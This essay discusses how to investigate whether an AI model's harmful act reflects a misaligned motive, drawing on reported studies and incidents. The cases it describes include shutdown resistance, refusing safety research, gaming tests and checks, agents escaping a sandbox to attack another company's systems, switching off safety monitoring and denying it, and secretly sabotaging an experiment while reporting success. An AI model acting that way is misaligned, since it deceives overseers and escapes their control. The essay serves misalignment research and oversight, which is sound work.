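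The third step can fail even if the second is true, because a model can know that a user would object to its method and still be trying to do what the user asked. According to the essay, Anthropic traced overly aggressive actions by Claude Mythos Preview to an excessive drive to complete the user's task. The essay calls this explanation benign, but under its own definitions such an act is misalignment if the model knew that the user wouldn't endorse it. An investigation therefore has to determine both whether the model knew this and whether its aim was harmful.

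As for the fourth step, even a clearly deliberate deletion would be weak evidence about other sessions. One deletion in 200,000 sessions is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true average rate between about 1 in 8 million and 1 in 36,000. If the motive appeared only in a special context, it might be absent everywhere else.

### Alarming acts with ordinary causes

The essay lists ten cases in which researchers investigated alarming behaviour and found a less alarming explanation. The cases were chosen to make this point, so the list doesn't show how often such behaviour has a benign cause. Some of the explanations also have much better support than others.

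One of the best-tested cases began with *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, in which Palisade Research examined whether models would try to stop people from turning them off. A model worked through maths problems until it learned that asking for the next one would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown, which looked like a drive to survive.

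Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* examined a simpler explanation. The model had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and it couldn't do both. The researchers ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each of several conditions and counted how often it complied at once:

| Condition | Runs with immediate compliance |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about a shutdown | 7% |
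| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that allowing a shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the problems are finished | 100% |

A model that first tried to save its answers counted as not complying, so the first row overstates Gemini's resistance. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs.

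If the models had a strong drive to survive, the threat of replacement should have made some difference. A weak drive is still possible, since 1,000 runs without resistance are compatible with a resistance rate of up to about 0.3%. The result also depends on the wording of the instructions. Palisade's clarified instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it, and Google DeepMind found them less effective than its own instructions. Palisade's later paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with 13 models. Surprisingly, the models were less likely to obey the instruction to allow a shutdown when it was in the system prompt than when it came from the user.

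One commenter on Google DeepMind's post objected that the explanation doesn't resolve the main worry, because a model that resists shutdown to finish its task has still worked out that staying on is useful, and the same reasoning would apply to many other tasks. Clear instructions may outweigh that reasoning without removing it. Another commenter replied that the results show only narrow reasoning about one task and can be explained without a general tendency towards self-preservation. Both could be right, since the experiments made a survival drive a less likely explanation but also revealed a strong drive to complete tasks, which can be dangerous in other settings.

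Other explanations on the essay's list are more tentative. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* tested whether three Claude models would sabotage safety research in a simulated AI company. None did, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to help with certain safety research. Their stated reasons included concerns about the direction of the research and their involvement in their own training. The essay reports that Anthropic examined similar refusals in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6 and found a different possible reason, that the model took the requests for attempts to trick it into misbehaving.

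In another case from the list, testers put false, defamatory material about Anthropic into Claude Opus 4.5's search results, and the model made up other results. Anthropic concluded that the model had taken the material for the kind of attack it had been trained to ignore.

The essay's researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to write a prompt that would make an older model better at mathematics in general. Kimi often put the answers to the practice problems into the prompt instead. When it had to write down after each turn whether it was at risk of doing this, it stopped. The essay attributes the original behaviour to poor judgement. But the requirement also showed Kimi that somebody cared about the issue, so a model that had been cheating knowingly might have stopped as well.

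### Testing a motive

The 2026 paper *Model Incrimination* describes a procedure for investigating such cases, which the essay calls model forensics. Investigators first read the chain of thought to collect hypotheses about why the model acted as it did. They then work out what each hypothesis predicts and change the environment to see which predictions hold. Nobody knows the true motive, so investigators can't check their answer directly and look for agreement between independent experiments.

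Chains of thought contain many possible motives, and it's easy to test only the most dramatic. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in misalignment research, recommends writing down two to five rival explanations, such as role-play, confusion or simple obedience to an instruction. Aditya and Gerson's *Why did my model do that* also separates motivating factors, which give a model a reason to act, from enabling factors, which lead it to act on a reason it already has. For the deleted test, pressure to finish might be a motivating factor, and knowing that nobody reviews the code might be an enabling one. Removing either could stop the deletions, even though only the pressure would be a motive.

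The clearest demonstration of the procedure is a case of apparent laziness. Researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking to add a type checker, a program that looks for certain errors in code, to an existing piece of software. The checker had to run before every commit (a saved set of changes). Kimi then had to commit a new file. The software already contained many errors, so the checker blocked the commit. In 13% of runs, Kimi violated its instructions by finding a workaround instead of fixing all the errors. Its reasoning often included remarks about how much work the repairs would be.

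If Kimi was avoiding work, it should use workarounds less often when there is less work to avoid. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the rate of workarounds fell smoothly. If Kimi had instead mistakenly thought that it shouldn't fix the errors, it should sometimes have said so when asked about the situation in the third person, but it never did. The first result is more convincing because few other explanations would predict a smooth decline.

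Laziness alone doesn't show that Kimi knew the user would disapprove. The researchers reasoned that a model with something to hide would try to hide it, so they let Kimi choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. Only a broad review would catch a workaround. Kimi did not choose a narrow review more often after a workaround than after an honest repair.

The researchers regard this as weak evidence of innocence. Kimi may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice, or been willing to cut corners but not to cover it up. If a model that knew it was breaking the rules gave itself away in this experiment half the time, and an innocent model never did, finding nothing would lower the probability of guilt from 50% only to 33%. If the guilty model gave itself away 20% of the time, the probability would fall only to 44%. The comparison is also noisy because 100 runs would produce only about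 13 workarounds. If Kimi chose the narrow review in 40% of those runs and 20% of the others, the gap would be only about 1.4 standard errors.

A model that can recognise a violation may also fail to recognise it at the time. *Why do models task game*, a follow-up from August 2026, studies models that appear to complete a task without doing so. In one experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to make a web dashboard load faster without changing how it looked, while the automatic check for both was temporarily switched off. In one run, the model noticed the missing check several times, rejected exploiting it, and at one point undid all its work. It finally submitted a fast version that spoiled the display and did not mention the problem in its description. That run looks like a knowing violation, but such behaviour occurred in only 2 of 77 runs.

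In other cases the same model used rough calculations to convince itself that it might have succeeded. Such a run is hard to classify as a mistake or as misalignment, because the definition of misalignment requires knowledge that the model had talked itself out of. The company's assistant may have done something similar when it wrote that the test might be out of date.

### Single incidents that belonged to a pattern

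An investigator who expects an innocent explanation can miss the first sign of a common problem. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skill, OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI initially described this as a particular incident involving several of its models, but its August report, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes a longer history.

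In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw cases of forbidden internet access and an agent leaving messages for other agents. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant the messages were. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that had contributed to the main model involved, and found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems and serious cases of unauthorised communication had become more frequent as training went on. Training was changing the weights during this period, so these were not one-off outputs from a model with fixed tendencies, though nobody could have known that from the first message alone.

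OpenAI identifies four tendencies that contributed to the incident: cheating for a higher score, persisting with tasks that seemed impossible, communicating without permission, and adopting other agents' goals. Context also mattered a great deal. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other. In later tests, the models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's usual software and system prompt.

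METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the scale of the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 used a shared message board that they weren't supposed to have, and about 700 took part in the attack. Agents often joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned task, so their participation counts as misalignment under the essay's definition. According to OpenAI, others saw the same messages and refused to take part.

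The 700 agents influenced one another, so they are not independent pieces of evidence about the models. One agent set up the main message board, more than 50 others found it within a few hours, and every message entered the context of the agents that read it. A few early steps therefore affected hundreds of runs, and the number of agents involved greatly overstates how often an agent working alone would have done the same.

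The motive remains partly in dispute, even with more than a thousand transcripts. OpenAI says a primary motive was to find solutions online, whereas METR thinks the agents attacked mainly to learn how the test would score them. The agents knowingly broke the rules, but they were also wrong about the scoring. They believed that a grader would check how they had obtained their answers, but OpenAI's version didn't, so their efforts could not have improved their scores.

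METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, and it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. A company investigating a single session can read the whole transcript itself, but should check it against logs the model couldn't have changed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR would also like investigators to retrain models without certain parts of the training data, to see which parts led to the behaviour.

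OpenAI now publishes reports on misaligned behaviour under a voluntary framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six. In one, a model in training wrote a note telling itself to feel no obligation to be subservient. The model wrote such notes 27 times, whereas a single note could be taken for a freak output. An OpenAI researcher called this relatively infrequent but still a cause for concern. We can't calculate a rate from the 27 occurrences without knowing the number of runs.

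OpenAI had no "satisfying explanation" for two cases it disclosed in October, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled safety guardrails* (2026). In both, an agent switched off safety monitoring while making routine changes to software. One agent had been told not to send messages about its task and apparently took this to include safety alerts. The other removed the monitoring, supposedly to match an existing version of the program, and later denied doing so. Both agents had considered keeping the monitoring and decided against it, so neither had simply overlooked it, though an over-literal reading of the instructions might explain much of this behaviour.

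OpenAI is investigating whether the agents were merely too persistent or had a specific tendency to evade monitoring. Its methods include resampling, experiments on activations, and paired evaluations. A useful pair would be two nearly identical tasks, one where the instructions seem to conflict with safety monitoring and one where they seem to conflict with a harmless notification. An agent that reads instructions too literally should switch off both about equally often, while one that tends to evade monitoring should switch off the monitoring more often.

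Researchers can also check whether a striking transcript is typical by rerunning the scenario. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this with a simulated AI laboratory in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. In the original transcript, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would remove part of a model's capacity for introspection. It reasoned that it would have to intervene subtly, secretly made the experiment ineffective, and reported that everything had gone well. Gemini secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 of 20 new runs. Kimi K2.6 intervened secretly in 1 of 20 runs, and ten other models never did in 200 runs.

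The original transcript was therefore typical of Gemini in that scenario. The true rate is probably between 34% and 74%, but it doesn't apply to ordinary use, because the researchers had searched for failures and adjusted the scenario partly using Gemini. The same calculation for Kimi gives a range from about 1% to 24%, so the behaviour in its single case could be rare or fairly common. Even Gemini's first transcript makes an honest mistake hard to believe, because Gemini wrote its plan to act subtly before it acted. The deleted test would look much worse if the assistant had written a similar plan before deleting it.

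### Asking the model

When the project leader asked direct questions, Gemini admitted what it had done and wrote that it had hidden its actions to avoid detection. The admission about the experiment was useful because the team could check it against the files. Its stated motive is harder to check, although it agrees with the reasoning Gemini wrote before acting.

A model's denial is weaker evidence than an admission. One of the agents in OpenAI's October cases denied an act that the record showed it had carried out. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models built to have one of 14 hidden behaviours each, such as excessive deference to the user or secret loyalty to a country. The models don't confess when asked directly, because the researchers trained them not to. This shows that a model can have a tendency and deny it, but not how often ordinary models do so.

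Models can also judge the same act differently depending on who did it. One example comes from the task in which Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated by reading a secret number from a file. When investigators asked Kimi at the end of the run whether its own reading of the file was legitimate, it said yes 80% of the time, but it never said yes when they asked in the third person, according to a comment on *Why did my model do that*. Kimi may have been excusing itself, or its earlier reasoning, which was still in its context, may have persuaded it that the act was allowed. Either way, a model's third-person verdict doesn't show what it thought while acting. This also weakens the conclusion that Kimi understood the type-checking task.

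Models seem to be better at describing their general character. *Emergently Misaligned Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness* (2026) studied models with emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful more generally. The researchers trained versions of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers or insecure code, then retrained them on good examples. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first stage and less harmful after the second, without seeing examples of their own behaviour. *Misaligned models rate themselves as more harmful*, a summary of the work, reports correlations of 0.79 to 0.90 between the harmfulness of the models' answers, their stated intentions and their self-ratings.

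The summary leaves open whether the models examined themselves or had learned a harmful persona that comes with a matching self-description. Studies that trained models to predict their own behaviour don't settle this, because their results conflict on whether a model predicts itself better than another model with the same training does. The answer hardly matters for the company, because the assistant's general tendencies haven't changed and its rating of itself should therefore be the same before and after the deletion.

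The company can still ask the assistant why it deleted the test, preferably many times, because each answer is also a random draw. The answers might suggest a hypothesis nobody had thought of. But the assistant will probably give a reason even if the deletion was a rare draw, in which case no fact about its motives distinguishes this session from thousands of others that ended normally.

### Do models have motives?

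So far, the investigation has treated the assistant much like a person who acts for reasons. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* discusses an objection to this, which it credits mainly to Jack Lindsey. A model may hold a belief at one token and not at the next. One part of the network may drive an action while another part represents the action as wrong, with little connection between them. Some influences on its behaviour may also come from the underlying language model, which learned to continue all kinds of text, rather than from the assistant character it normally plays. If so, a question like "Did the assistant know?" may have no single answer.

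A related view is that context selects among several patterns of behaviour. *Emergent misalignment as contextual role inference* proposes that models with emergent misalignment switch between an aligned role and a misaligned one in response to subtle cues. A low rate of bad behaviour would then reflect competition between roles rather than noise. This would make the deletion more worrying, because the assistant might do other harmful things while in the same role.

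The company could look for signs of this by continuing the recorded session many times from just after the deletion and giving the assistant unrelated tasks. If the assistant had switched roles, it should misbehave unusually often in those tasks too. The test would need a control, because the deletion and the misleading report remain in the context and could themselves encourage more misbehaviour. For instance, the company could insert the same two steps into an ordinary session and compare the results.

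The essay answers the objection by defining "motive" more weakly, as a simple factor that helps explain what a model does across a variety of contexts. This is close to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, on which it makes sense to attribute beliefs and desires to a system if doing so helps predict its behaviour. Kimi's laziness counts as a motive, whether or not Kimi felt reluctant, because the amount of work predicted how often it used a workaround.

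This definition makes claims about motives testable, but with enough exceptions, any pattern of behaviour can be made to fit some motive. The factor therefore has to be simple, and its predictions have to come before the results. It also matters where the behaviour stops. The essay's researchers found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that prompting hardly reduced this, but most of the cheating disappeared when it played against a human. If the motive were simply to win, the model should have cheated in both settings, so the motive must be narrower.

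*Why do models task game* also looks for a factor shared across tasks. Models that cheated more often in agentic work also tended to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a command that doesn't exist. The researchers suggest that a general willingness to bluff explains both, but they call the evidence weak because the developers' priorities could also have produced both habits.

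On this definition, no single output can establish a motive, because a motive has to explain behaviour in more than one context. To check whether its assistant wanted to hide a failure, the company would have to vary how hard the test is to fix and how likely anyone is to notice a deletion. Since deletions ordinarily occur only a few times per million sessions, it would need the estimation methods for rare behaviour, or runs that start just after the sentence about the outdated test. If deletions became more common as repairs got harder and reviews less likely, that would support the suspicion. If no such change affected the rate, a wish to hide a failure would not explain the assistant's behaviour, even if such a wish appeared in the recorded chain of thought.
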